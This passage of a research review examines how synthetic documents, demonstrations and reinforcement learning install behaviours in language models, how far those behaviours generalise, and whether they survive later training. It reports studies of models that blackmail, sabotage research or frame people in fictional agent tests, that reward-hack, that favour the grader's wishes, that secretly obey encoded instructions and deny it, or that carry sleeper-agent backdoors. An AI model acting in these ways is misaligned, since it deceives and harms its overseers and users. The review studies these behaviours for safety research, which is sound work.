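*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an experiment that trained a model on about 20,000 documents saying that a claim was false but that Qwen3 believed it. The model learned what Qwen3 supposedly believed. For three of five harmless claims, it also asserted the claim as true, mainly when the system prompt told it that it was Qwen or asked it to play Qwen. It did so less when the prompt said it was Claude or when there was no system prompt.

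Some claims were exceptions. The model asserted that the Great Wall is visible from space under the Claude prompt too, perhaps because that misconception is already common. It hardly adopted a false claim about haemoglobin under any ordinary Qwen prompt, and it adopted harmful claims, such as those about toxic chemicals, much less than most harmless ones.

The model seems to have stored a claim about a character, which it acts on when it answers as that character. This could also be the mechanism for AuditBench's PRISM-4. But "You are Qwen3" may instead have worked as an instruction to behave as the documents describe.

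The rest of the text may explain why these results differ from those of Slocum and colleagues, whose warnings failed. Their documents gave a single warning and then presented the claim as true, while the Qwen documents were about a mistaken belief throughout.

### A weaker sense of what is real

Training on documents can also change a model's beliefs about things the documents don't mention. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, asked models whether various people, companies and substances were real or fictional. The original Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3 per cent chance of being real, and this rose to 53 per cent after training on AuditBench's documents. For Harry Potter, it rose from 1 to 55 per cent.

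A model that accepts a false claim may have become more credulous in general. Starting each document with a tag and excluding that tag from the loss, as in Slocum and colleagues' procedure, removed much of this effect but also weakened the trained behaviour.

Nutter and colleagues propose a different remedy, which they call grafting. They train the base model, the version from before any chat training, on the documents and add the resulting weight change Δ to the finished chat model:

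W = W(chat) + Δ, where Δ = W(base after documents) − W(base)

If a weight is 2.0 in the base model, 2.3 after the documents and 2.5 in the chat model, the graft sets it to 2.8. The table compares the two methods on five false claims in Qwen3-14B, at a stage of direct training when the claims were about equally strong. All scores are out of 100.

| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Separation of real from made-up things | Consistency of preferences |
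|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 | 65.3 |
| Chat model trained on documents | 84.2 | 66.3 | 60.3 | 33.1 |
| Chat model with graft | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 | 60.1 |

The graft installed the claims with far less damage, so most of the credulity is a side effect that belief doesn't require. The result also shows that a weight change learned before chat training can work in a chat-trained model. The two kinds of training must therefore leave the relevant parts of the network fairly compatible.

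A model's acceptance of what documents describe doesn't show that it will behave that way. In Llama 3.3 70B, grafted and directly trained models were both at least 94 per cent confident that the companies and other things invented for AuditBench's documents were real. But the grafted models scored only 42.5 out of 100 for showing the hidden behaviours, compared with 74.6 for the directly trained ones and 27.2 for the original model. In Qwen3-14B, the gap between grafted and directly trained models was only about seven points. These results don't rule out a stored claim as the cause of the behaviour, because believing that an invented laboratory exists is different from believing a claim about oneself.

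### A belief that fails to steer later learning

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, tested whether an installed belief affects what a model learns next. Models that learn to reward hack, or earn reward by exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored, can become broadly misaligned. A system prompt that presents the hacking as acceptable during training can prevent that misalignment, so they asked whether training on synthetic documents beforehand could do the same.

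They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that described reward hacking as a useful way to find weaknesses in AI training, mixed with an equal number of ordinary texts. The trained model passed belief tests much like those Slocum and colleagues had used. It approved of reward hacking more than the original model did, even when challenged, and judged examples of its own hacking more favourably.

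The model next underwent reinforcement learning on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests. It could earn the reward by ending the program before the tests ran or by writing the expected answers into its code. Jose and Stastny then averaged ten measures of misalignment, including whether the model would frame a colleague to expand its role.

Training on the documents made models that learned to hack more misaligned. Their misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for hacking models that had seen no documents. The document-trained models' higher starting score doesn't explain this result. The starting difference came almost entirely from one test, in which a model could use blackmail to stop a monitoring system. Without that test, reward hacking raised the score from 0.298 to 0.432 in document-trained models and from 0.265 to 0.298 in the others. The system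 prompt kept misalignment close to that of models that never learned to hack.

Jose and Stastny also tested whether the early misalignment came from training on too high a proportion of synthetic documents. When they raised the share of ordinary text from 50 per cent to 90 and 99 per cent, the misalignment score rose slightly. They measured these models only before reinforcement learning, so we don't know whether more ordinary text would have changed what the models learned from hacking.

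One possible explanation is that the documents praised a different behaviour from the one that was rewarded. A sample document praises AI systems that find loopholes and tell their developers, while the reinforcement learning rewarded cheating whether or not the model reported it. A model could accept the document and still treat unreported cheating as misconduct. The trained model's greater approval of its own hacking is evidence against this explanation, but doesn't rule it out.

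Jose and Stastny instead suspect that documents can add an association more easily than break one the model learned from its original training data. In a second experiment, about 19,000 documents said that AI systems that reward hack tend to judge actions by their consequences. After the same reinforcement learning, the model used this kind of moral reasoning much more often. Reward hacking had no such effect on a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

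They conclude that documents can change a model's stated attitude without changing the associations that shape its later learning. The evidence comes from one model and one set of tasks, and a larger or more specific set of documents might change those associations too. If this is right, a preference for Italian food should be relatively easy to install, because the documents don't have to overturn anything the model already associates with that food.

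## Which routes make a behaviour carry over to new situations?

A model trained to recommend Italian food for dinner parties should probably recommend it for a wedding too, but it shouldn't mention it when a user needs help with a spreadsheet. Training covers only a fraction of the situations in which a model will be used, so the behaviour can fail to appear where developers want it or appear where they don't, as in emergent misalignment.

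Many experiments on this question change several things at once. A new training route often comes with more varied data, or with text that explains the behaviour as well as showing it, and either can affect how far the behaviour carries over to new situations.

### One sentence added to 150 maths problems

de la Fuente and Conmy tested the effect of an explanation on a deliberately trivial behaviour. They trained Qwen3-4B on 150 elementary maths problems whose worked solutions ended with the answer in a box. They wanted the model to box its answers to every kind of question, so they tested it on seven other subjects, such as gifts, food and technical help.

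When trained on examples alone, the model boxed its answers mainly in maths. In a second version of the training text, every solution began with the same sentence, stating that the assistant always puts its final answer in a box. The rest of the text was unchanged, but the model now boxed nearly all of its answers on other subjects.

| Training data | Boxed answers on other subjects |
|---|---|
| Examples only | 10.3% |
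| Examples that begin with the reason | 94.5% |
| The same, with no loss on the boxed answer | 97.4% |
| Examples that begin with "This is one question from a larger set of problems" | 62.5% |
| Examples that begin with "I always put my full effort into every question" | 44.5% |
| Examples that begin with other neutral sentences | 21.5–24.7% |

The version with no loss on the boxed answer was trained to write the sentence giving the reason and the working, but never the box, so its boxes must have followed from the rest of the text. When the researchers wrote that sentence at the start of an answer themselves, the model also became more likely to add a box. In a separate run on Qwen3.5-4B, they placed the sentence anywhere in the first five sentences instead of always first, and the model still boxed 95.6 per cent of its answers on other subjects.

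The neutral sentences complicate this account. They don't mention boxes, so if only the meaning of the reason mattered, they should have left the rate near 10 per cent. De la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the 62.5 per cent, though they note that the sentence that produced it may make any question look like a problem with a formatted answer.

Another possibility is that the model learned to open every answer with the same sentence, whatever the subject, and then continue as it had in training, with a box at the end. The sentence would act as a cue that the model writes for itself. A cue can't be the whole explanation, because some neutral sentences worked much less well than others and none worked nearly as well as the reason. But since it may explain part of the effect, we can't attribute the entire rise from 10.3 to 94.5 per cent to the model understanding a policy.

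de la Fuente and Conmy also varied the reasons in their animal-welfare experiment. One set of answers recommended, for instance, moving a harmless spider outdoors because it may be able to suffer. Another set made the same recommendation because it avoids mess. The model trained on the moral reasons expressed more concern for animals on new prompts, and it still gave ordinary answers to questions about code. However, the judge scored how much concern an answer expressed, and the practical answers had never expressed any, so part of the difference was built into the measure.

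### Why Claude should behave well

Anthropic saw a larger version of this effect when it tried to stop Claude Sonnet 4 from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. In these tests, the model acts as an agent and can reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. It misbehaved in these ways 22 per cent of the time on average.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained the model on about 10,000 transcripts of very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only to 15 per cent. They then generated new transcripts with an extra instruction, such as to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to act openly. They removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved well in these transcripts too, but was more likely to discuss its values. With the best instruction,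 the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

In a quite different dataset, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice improved behaviour about as much as training on 85 million tokens of the agent dilemmas, which had brought the rate down to about 1 per cent. The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated audit, whereas training directly on the dilemmas had done little to improve behaviour in other situations.

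In the last step of producing the advice, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without this step the rate was 19 per cent. The rewriting probably improved the answers in several ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reasons. The study also has no equivalent of the neutral sentence. The advice covered many parts of the constitution, which may have made it more varied than the agent dilemmas. But good conduct alone wasn't enough, because the first 10,000 transcripts contained plenty of it.

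All of these runs used demonstrations. Kutasov and colleagues mention that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but they give no figures. If that's right, the content of the data mattered more than the training route in this case.

They tested variety separately, within reinforcement learning. Their usual training tasks were chats in which a user asks for something harmful. To these they added more complex system prompts and descriptions of tools that the model never needed. Behaviour in the agent dilemmas then improved somewhat faster. Since the training route and the users' requests stayed the same, this is fairly clean evidence that varied contexts help good behaviour carry over to new situations, although the effect was small.

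### Documents that explain the demonstrations

Documents can also give a model reasons for its behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AI systems that behave admirably, then on ordinary chats. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the documents did not target blackmail.

Midtraining is a stage between a model's original training and its training as an assistant. In *Model Spec Midtraining* (May 2026), Chloe Li and colleagues proposed a version in which the model trains on documents that discuss the principles it should follow, and then on demonstrations. In one experiment, the demonstrations show a liking for cream cheese, and the documents connect this liking either with affordability or with America. The experiment tests whether the model goes on to favour cheap things or American things in general.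 The demonstrations are the same in both cases, so any difference between the models must come from the documents.

They also tested whether documents reduce the kind of misbehaviour that Kutasov and colleagues studied. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) re-measured the published models in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* and got similar results. The table gives the misbehaviour rate.

| Model | Before this training | Demonstrations only | Documents, then demonstrations |
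|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, original report | 68% | 48% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, re-measured | 67% | 48% | 3% |
| Qwen3-32B, original report | 54% | 14% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B, re-measured | 51% | 14% | 11% |

The documents made a very large difference to Qwen2.5 but little to Qwen3, where demonstrations had already produced most of the effect. De la Fuente and Conmy ran their own evaluation of Qwen3 and found that the rate fell from 12.3 to 4.3 per cent. The whole drop came from scenarios about exfiltration, or moving data out without permission. In scenarios about murder, the rate rose from 4.7 to 8.7 per cent.

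A lower rate after both stages doesn't show that the documents changed what the model learned from the demonstrations. They might simply have improved its behaviour by themselves. Baines and colleagues separate these effects by training four versions of a model and computing

T(both) − T(demonstrations only) − T(documents only) + T(neither)

where T is the strength of the trait. Suppose the four scores are 0.80, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.30 in that order. Documents alone add 0.20 and demonstrations alone add 0.05, so if the two effects were independent, the combined score would be 0.55. The formula gives the extra 0.25.

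Baines and colleagues repeated the cream-cheese experiment on six models, with two traits each. The extra effect was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginal in one and indistinguishable from zero in five. The largest values were 0.199 for affordability in one model and 0.160 for America in another, and neither model showed a clear effect for the other trait. So documents can change what a model learns from demonstrations, but not reliably at this scale.

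### When the examples fit two motives

Baines and colleagues got a much stronger effect in a fictional world called Dispatch, in which an AI clerk assigns trading crews to voyages. The clerk can follow a charter, which ranks qualified crews by rules such as who has had the fewest runs this year, or it can choose the cheapest crew. The researchers trained two copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks with one motive or the other. Both copies then learned from the same 8,192 demonstrations, in which the charter's top-ranked crew was always the cheapest.

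In new cases where the motives conflicted, the charter model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 92 per cent of the time. Both models were trained on the same demonstrations, which fitted both motives, so the documents determined how the behaviour carried over.

This broke down when the researchers replaced just 164 of the demonstrations, or 2 per cent, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, and the other model chose the cheapest crew 46 per cent of the time. In the replication of Chloe Li and colleagues' work on Qwen2.5, making 2 per cent of the demonstrations contrary raised misbehaviour from 6 to 31 per cent, still well below the 65 per cent for a model without the documents.

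Documents also did less for rules that the demonstrations left out. The charter has seven clauses that can decide a choice. When the demonstrations favoured the charter outright but covered only five of these clauses, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent without the charter documents. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the figures were 37 and 26 per cent. These gains shrank when the documents described the two missing clauses without giving worked examples of them. Some of the apparent learning from descriptions may therefore come from worked examples in the documents.

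In another experiment, demonstrating some rules of a programming language reduced the use of others. Baines and colleagues invented a language, Python 4, described eight of its rules in documents, and then demonstrated four of them. In the largest model, use of the demonstrated rules rose from 75.8 to 91.2 per cent, while use of the other four fell from 74.6 to 49.6 per cent. The model may have learned that Python 4 programs look like the demonstrations, which didn't use the other four rules.

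### Where documents made little difference

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) reported less encouraging results. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. They trained one on about 230,000 documents (340 million tokens) in which fictional AI systems choose the right action, another on the same number of documents in which they choose the wrong one, and the third on neither set. All three then had supervised training and reinforcement learning on maths, code and similar tasks, but no safety training.

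On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three versions ranked in the expected order. In free conversation, the two document-trained versions mostly scored about the same, and both scored at least as well as the version without documents. On one test of concern for human well-being, the version trained on documents about bad behaviour scored higher than the one trained on documents about good behaviour. When the models worked as agents, all three had about the same average score.

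OpenAI suggests that the documents may have made the subject of alignment more salient, whichever way the stories ended. That would explain why both sets of documents helped in conversation. It would also mean that the topic of the documents affected the model's behaviour in new situations more than the recommendations in them did.

Anthropic's documents may have worked better for several reasons. They described Claude's own character and principles, while OpenAI's were scenarios about fictional AI systems. Anthropic's subsequent reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and improved it further, whereas OpenAI's focused on solving problems. Anthropic also tested Claude models, which already had a character for the documents to describe. These differences make it hard to tell whether behaviour trained through documents generally carries over to agentic tasks.

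*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, a study from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compared training on conversations with training on documents. The researchers trained some models on liberal or conservative conversations and others on documents about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical diagnoses. The conversations had less effect on questions further from their subject, but they also influenced a separate task that measures gender bias. The documents changed the models' attitudes only on closely related questions and did not change their behaviour on other tasks.

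The researchers conclude that stated preferences carry over to actions more readily than facts taught through documents. But the two groups learned about different subjects and were tested on different tasks, so the contrast may have little to do with the format. Kutasov and colleagues compared formats while keeping the content roughly constant, by turning each document about Claude into a question-and-answer chat. The documents taught facts about the constitution better than the chats did, but their advantage was small on open-ended questions about the model's values, which are closer to behaviour.

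### Does supervised training memorise?

Chu and colleagues concluded in 2025 that models memorise when trained with supervised fine-tuning and generalise when trained with reinforcement learning. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, traces this claim, the best known on the subject, to tests on an arithmetic card game and navigation tasks. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) reports that on altered versions of the tasks, supervised training lowered performance by up to 80 per cent, while reinforcement learning raised it by up to 61 per cent.

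Later work found that whether supervised training generalises depends on how researchers do it. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths solutions with long written reasoning. After one pass through the data, they saw the familiar pattern of much better maths and small or negative changes elsewhere. After eight passes, the model's accuracy on the science questions in GPQA had risen from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent, and its score on a coding test from 37.5 to 55.1. Several scores fell before they rose, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the training didn't generalise.

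The written reasoning seems to be what carried over. When Ren and colleagues removed it and kept only the short solutions, the GPQA score reached just 48.3 per cent. With long reasoning about Countdown, a simple number game with no scientific content, the score reached 53.0 per cent. The model had apparently learned habits such as checking its work and abandoning approaches that failed. Weaker models trained on the same maths data mostly learned to write longer answers.

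Trained models also complied with harmful requests more often, even though the training data never mentioned refusing them. They sometimes justified complying by deciding that the request was for educational purposes. The increase was much larger with the written reasoning, which had also helped the skill spread, than without it.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, compared supervised training with reinforcement learning by training Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and testing it on other kinds of reasoning. Reinforcement learning raised the model's average score on the non-maths tests from 33.8 to 43.8. Supervised training on one correct solution per problem gave similar results to reinforcement learning in maths but did less well on the other tests.

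However, reinforcement learning had used eight solutions per problem. When Hou and colleagues used the same total number for supervised training, about 138,000, it did as well as reinforcement learning on the other tasks, even though about 98,000 of those solutions had wrong final answers. They suggest that the wrong solutions still contained useful steps. Larger datasets also included more of the unusual ways to solve a problem, and they argue that the improvement on other tasks came from these rare methods.

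Supervised training did better than reinforcement learning when 90 per cent of its example solutions came from the reinforcement-trained model and 10 per cent from a larger model. This is evidence against the idea that the supervised objective can only produce memorisation, but supervised training still depended on reinforcement learning for most of its data. The result suggests that much of reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the amount and variety of text it generates, and that demonstrations can pass this advantage on.

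### The same ambiguous task with a reward

Skills have right answers, so findings about them may not apply to dispositions. Dispatch allows a comparison using something closer to an installed motive. Baines and colleagues added the effect of the charter documents to a finished chat model, Gemma-4-26B-A4B, and then taught it the ambiguous task by either demonstration or reward.

After training on demonstrations, the charter documents raised the share of charter choices by 34 percentage points over a control. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the increase was 8 points, and all the models tended to prefer the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing, it followed the charter moderately more often than the control even before reinforcement learning, and this advantage shrank slightly during reinforcement learning.

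In this experiment, the motive in the documents carried over to new cases better with supervised training than with reinforcement learning, the reverse of what Chu and colleagues' slogan suggests. One explanation is that both motives earned the reward, and reinforcement learning strengthened the one the model was initially more likely to act on. Geodesic calls this a rich-get-richer dynamic. The researchers did not test this explanation, and most of their conditions had only one training run.

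### When the reward itself becomes the goal

Reinforcement learning can also spread behaviour that developers never intended to reward. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) that models that learned to cheat on tasks used in real training became more broadly misaligned. In *Shallow Beliefs*, a smaller test of the same effect, a system prompt that approved of the cheating largely prevented it from spreading. As with the boxed answers, the words accompanying a behaviour in training affected how far it carried over.

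A model that cheats in many tasks may have learned many separate tricks, or it may have learned to look for whatever earns reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent from earlier research to illustrate why such possibilities are hard to tell apart. The agent earned a reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level, and it learned to run to the right. During training, this looked the same as pursuing the coin.

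Højmark and colleagues used synthetic documents to separate such explanations in language models. They taught a model that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then checked which its behaviour followed. They tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training, and later versions followed the grader's wishes more. Deliberately training gpt-oss-120b, an open model, to reward-hack increased the average shift towards the grader's wishes from 33 to 86 per cent, according to Apollo Research, which carried out the study with OpenAI.

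A positive result here is informative because the model must use what it has learned about the grader to follow it. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because the documents might have failed to install a belief that guides action, as *Shallow Beliefs* suggests can happen. The test would then underestimate the model's tendency to seek reward.

*Physics of RL*, a forum post, proposes that variety explains why training would favour a general interest in reward over separate tricks. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a round of training in one environment doubles the weight of every strategy that earns reward there. At the start, a trick that works only in that environment has a weight of 16, and reward-seeking, which works everywhere, has a weight of 1.

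After ten rounds in a single environment, the weights of the trick and of reward-seeking have both doubled ten times, so the trick still leads by 16 to 1. If the ten rounds are instead spread over ten environments, each with its own trick, every trick doubles once, from 16 to 32, while reward-seeking doubles ten times, from 1 to 1,024, and leads each trick by 32 to 1. The example leaves out the extra reinforcement that likelier strategies receive, but it shows why a strategy that is rare at first can win if it works in enough environments.

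In the post's model, reward-seeking can start out less likely and still dominate if training is varied enough. The variety required grows roughly as a power of how unlikely reward-seeking was at first. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) also predicts that more varied training with the same amount of computation favours strategies that work across environments.

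This makes variety less reassuring than it was in Kutasov and colleagues' experiment. It should favour whichever strategy earns reward in every situation, which could be good conduct or pleasing the grader, depending on the rewards. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) report a favourable case in *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*. They rewarded beneficial traits in realistic scenarios, and behaviour improved on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains the training hadn't covered.

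### What carry-over reveals about the mechanism

The limits of a behaviour can give a clue to what activates it. In tests by Kutasov and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged cancer research more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, so its good behaviour seems to have depended partly on its representation of the Claude character. Similarly, a model that puts only its mathematical answers in boxes probably has something like a trigger for maths.

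If two models respond differently to the same new prompt, their computations must differ somewhere, but the difference may be small. As with the rank-one updates for Italian food, two models could use the same direction and differ only in when it is active, so that one boxes only its maths answers and the other boxes all its answers. We therefore can't tell from how far a behaviour carries over whether two training routes produced the same direction.

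Similar carry-over is also weak evidence of a shared mechanism. The agent that runs to the right and an agent that heads for the coin behave identically until someone moves the coin, and a researcher would have to suspect a difference to think of that test. The two charter models in Dispatch, one trained with the 2 per cent of contrary examples and one without, discussed and endorsed the charter about equally often in ordinary chat, and only their choices of crew showed that they had learned different things.

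Højmark and colleagues' method comes closer to a causal test because it changes what the model believes about the grader and measures whether the behaviour changes too. It can show that a belief contributes to the behaviour, but not which features or attention heads are involved. A model's own account of its reasons is less reliable. After reinforcement learning, the charter-trained Gemma model often used the charter to narrow down the crews, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest one. Baines and colleagues could not tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

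## Which routes leave a behaviour that survives later training?

A behaviour that carries over to new questions can still disappear when the model is trained further. Developers usually train a model in several stages, and users often fine-tune open models again. In the two studies that compare routes most directly, behaviours trained with documents survived better than those trained with demonstrations, but in one of them the advantage had vanished by the end. The kind of later training seems to matter at least as much as the route.

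### Erased, suppressed or still present

Suppose a model trained to prefer Italian food recommends it in 12 per cent of its answers. After further training on computer code, the rate falls to 3 per cent, where it was before the preference was trained in. Researchers call this loss of an installed behaviour during unrelated training wash-out. If the rate had stayed near 12 per cent, the preference would have persisted. When the rate falls, the later training may have erased the preference from the weights, or it may only have suppressed it, leaving a mechanism that no longer affects the answers but could do so again. The expression rate is 3 per cent in both cases, so it cannot show which happened.

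Researchers test whether a behaviour was erased or only suppressed by trying to bring it back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) does this in two ways: retraining the model on the data that first produced the behaviour, and training it on unrelated reasoning problems. If the behaviour returns during unrelated training, some of it probably remained in the model. A quick return on the original data is weaker evidence, unless a fresh copy of the model takes longer to learn the behaviour.

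Testing whether a behaviour survives later training requires giving the original model the same training, as a control. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) trained models to stop following cues in the prompt, then fine-tuned them on ordinary instructions. The Gemma models lost between 19 and 45 per cent of their improvement. But the original model also followed cues more after the same fine-tuning, and subtracting that increase left a loss within the noise.

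*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) builds such a control into its measure:

persistence = (S(both) − S(second only)) / (S(first only) − S(second only))

S is the safety score. The first stage is safety training, and the second is training for helpfulness. With scores of 0.8 after both stages, 0.5 after only the second and 0.9 after only the first, persistence is 0.75. In this study's agents, most of the safety gain survived the second stage.

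### Why general ability has to be measured too

Later training can appear to remove a behaviour when it has only damaged the model, so the loss of a behaviour is informative only if it is larger than the loss of ability. Suppose later training cuts both the rate of a behaviour and the model's maths score to 60 per cent of their original values. Swapping in a broken model for four questions out of ten would produce the same result.

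Whether a behaviour survives also depends on how capable the model is when later training begins. If installing the behaviour damaged the model, as it did in some of the model organisms that Wang and colleagues tested, later training on fluent text has more to repair and may remove the behaviour in the process.

### Documents before demonstrations

de la Fuente and Conmy made the most direct comparison of routes. They took two public versions of Qwen3-32B from the work on Model Spec Midtraining. One had learned only from demonstrations that apply a philosophy of impermanence, which makes the model less likely to commit murder or smuggle out data in fictional scenarios. The other had first trained on documents about the same philosophy. They then trained both on generic questions that Qwen3-32B had answered itself, and measured how far misbehaviour climbed back towards its original rate.

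At its worst point, the version trained on demonstrations alone had lost 88 per cent of the installed effect, while the version trained on documents first had lost 39 per cent. Both models' scores on the GPQA science questions rose during the same training, so the loss was not part of a general decline.

The gap is large, but it comes from a single run of each version. The version with documents also had more training in total. Before any further training, it misbehaved less and scored higher on GPQA (56.6 against 46.0), so it had less damage to repair. The experiment compares demonstrations alone with demonstrations plus documents, so it doesn't show how well documents would work alone.

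The order of training made an even bigger difference. When de la Fuente and Conmy mixed the model's own generic answers into the demonstrations from the start, misbehaviour averaged 4.0 per cent over three runs, with a GPQA score of 68.7. In an older run that used such answers only after the demonstrations, GPQA reached 71.2, but misbehaviour returned to 41.0 per cent, close to the original model's rate. The two approaches were not tested from the same checkpoint, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the generic answers undid the trained behaviour only when they came after the demonstrations.

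### Compassion for animals

The second comparison is between documents and question-and-answer pairs. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 examples of one or the other. The documents portrayed competent institutions and AI assistants as naturally caring about animals. The researchers tested both models on 26 questions about animal welfare, then trained them on ordinary instructions unrelated to animals.

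| | Documents | Question-and-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Before unrelated training | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| After 2,500 unrelated examples | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| After 5,000 unrelated examples | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The document-trained model started far ahead of the other model, was slightly ahead halfway through the later training and had no lead by the end. Its lead is hard to attribute to the document format, because it had learned from 5.12 million tokens about compassion and the other model from 0.19 million.

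The bottom row is odd because training on data unrelated to animals raised the score of the model trained on pairs by ten points. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suspect that the two sets of question-and-answer data differ in structure. The test may also reward well-organised answers in general, in which case part of the final score doesn't reflect the installed value. The document-trained model's fall from 76.8 to 47.9 is too large to explain this way, so at least in this case, the document-trained value was easy to remove.

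In a separate experiment on the base version of Llama, ordinary supervised training greatly reduced the compassion the model had learned from documents, but reinforcement learning from a reward model's scores did not. The documents also had a stronger effect when they described compassion as a trait of AI assistants and not just as good practice.

Other researchers had found that values from documents survive supervised training. Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the order of training may explain the disagreement, since those researchers added their documents before the model had learned to be an assistant. The Dispatch experiments fit this suggestion. Baines and colleagues trained base models on charter documents, then on 100 million tokens of ordinary instructions, and then on ambiguous examples, and the models' choices still mostly depended on the charter.

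The motive survived unrelated training, but 2 per cent contrary examples were enough to override it. Even then, the charter may have kept some influence. Price had hardly mattered before the contrary examples, but after them the model chose the charter's crew much less often as that crew became more expensive. It behaved as if it were weighing the charter against cost and giving cost more weight than before.

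### Behaviours that vanish almost at once

Some installed behaviours are easily lost in later training. In one experiment, researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in a user's message and to deny doing so. It obeyed about 82 per cent of these instructions at first, but only 8 per cent after training on 500 examples of ordinary instruction-following. Another model, trained simply never to say the word "smile", said it in 175 of 200 test answers after 4,000 such examples.

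This can make a safety technique look far better than it is. When the same researchers gave the first model training meant to make it honest, it admitted to following a hidden instruction 59 per cent of the time, up from less than 1 per cent. But it had almost stopped following hidden instructions, and it also confessed on 28 per cent of the prompts that contained none, so counting only confessions would have made the training look successful.

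In a small follow-up, teaching a behaviour through documents did not protect it from later training. A model that had learned from documents to flatter its users did so in 22 of 25 answers before honesty training and in none afterwards. Training on ordinary instructions had a very similar effect. Another model had learned from documents that Ed Sheeran had won an Olympic gold medal. This belief survived somewhat better, with the model's score on questions about the claim falling from 77 to 29 per cent, possibly because the belief altered something the model already knew about, while an arbitrary new habit has no other use in the network. The comparison is only rough because the two models were trained from different base models.

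### Prompts, LoRA and full-weight training

de la Fuente and Conmy took their question from earlier work on triggered behaviours, or backdoors. In the largest of these experiments, researchers installed 15 backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B, such as insulting the user or bringing up cats. They then trained the models to talk like pirates, on text from another model that never contained a trigger, and compared the loss of each backdoor with the loss of maths ability.

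Pirate training removed backdoors that existed only as an instruction in the system prompt, without reducing maths performance. The instruction was present throughout that training, and the model probably learned to ignore a prompt that never changed. When the researchers added the instruction only at test time, the backdoor still worked after pirate training, but a different kind of training, unrelated to the backdoors, removed it.

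Backdoors trained into all the weights outlasted those trained with LoRA, and the gap shrank as the LoRA rank increased. The most durable model organisms had lost about a quarter of their bad behaviour on average by the time pirate training had lowered their maths score by 10 per cent. The most fragile were those whose later training kept adjusting the same LoRA matrices. This makes sense because those matrices hold the whole backdoor, and every later update changes them directly.

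de la Fuente and Conmy saw the last effect too. Continuing with the same LoRA matrices eroded good behaviour more than starting new ones or training all the weights. But when they compared a LoRA installation with a full-weight one under the same later training, the two survived about equally well. In the model that obeyed hidden instructions, raising the rank from 8 to 256 did not help at all. So the advantage of full-weight training is fairly well established for these 15 backdoors in one small model, and doubtful elsewhere.

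Durability differed as strikingly between behaviours as between training methods. Some backdoors survived later training even when they were trained in with LoRA, while others did not survive even with full-weight training. Behaviours lasted longer when the trigger was an explicit request for them, perhaps because the model could already follow such requests.

Later training does not always erase what a model learned most recently. Llama learned the answers to a general-knowledge exam, then went through the pirate training, and still kept most of the answers. However, memorised answers may need smaller changes to the weights than a new habit does.

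### Repeating *Sleeper Agents*

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave after a trigger and found that standard safety training failed to remove the backdoor. Several groups then had trouble building equally durable model organisms. One group copied the original set-up as closely as it could, training two Llama models to answer any question with repeated declarations of hatred when the trigger was present. The table shows whether two kinds of later training removed the behaviour.

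| Model | Training answers first written with reasoning | Optimiser | After training on helpful answers | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | Survived | Survived |

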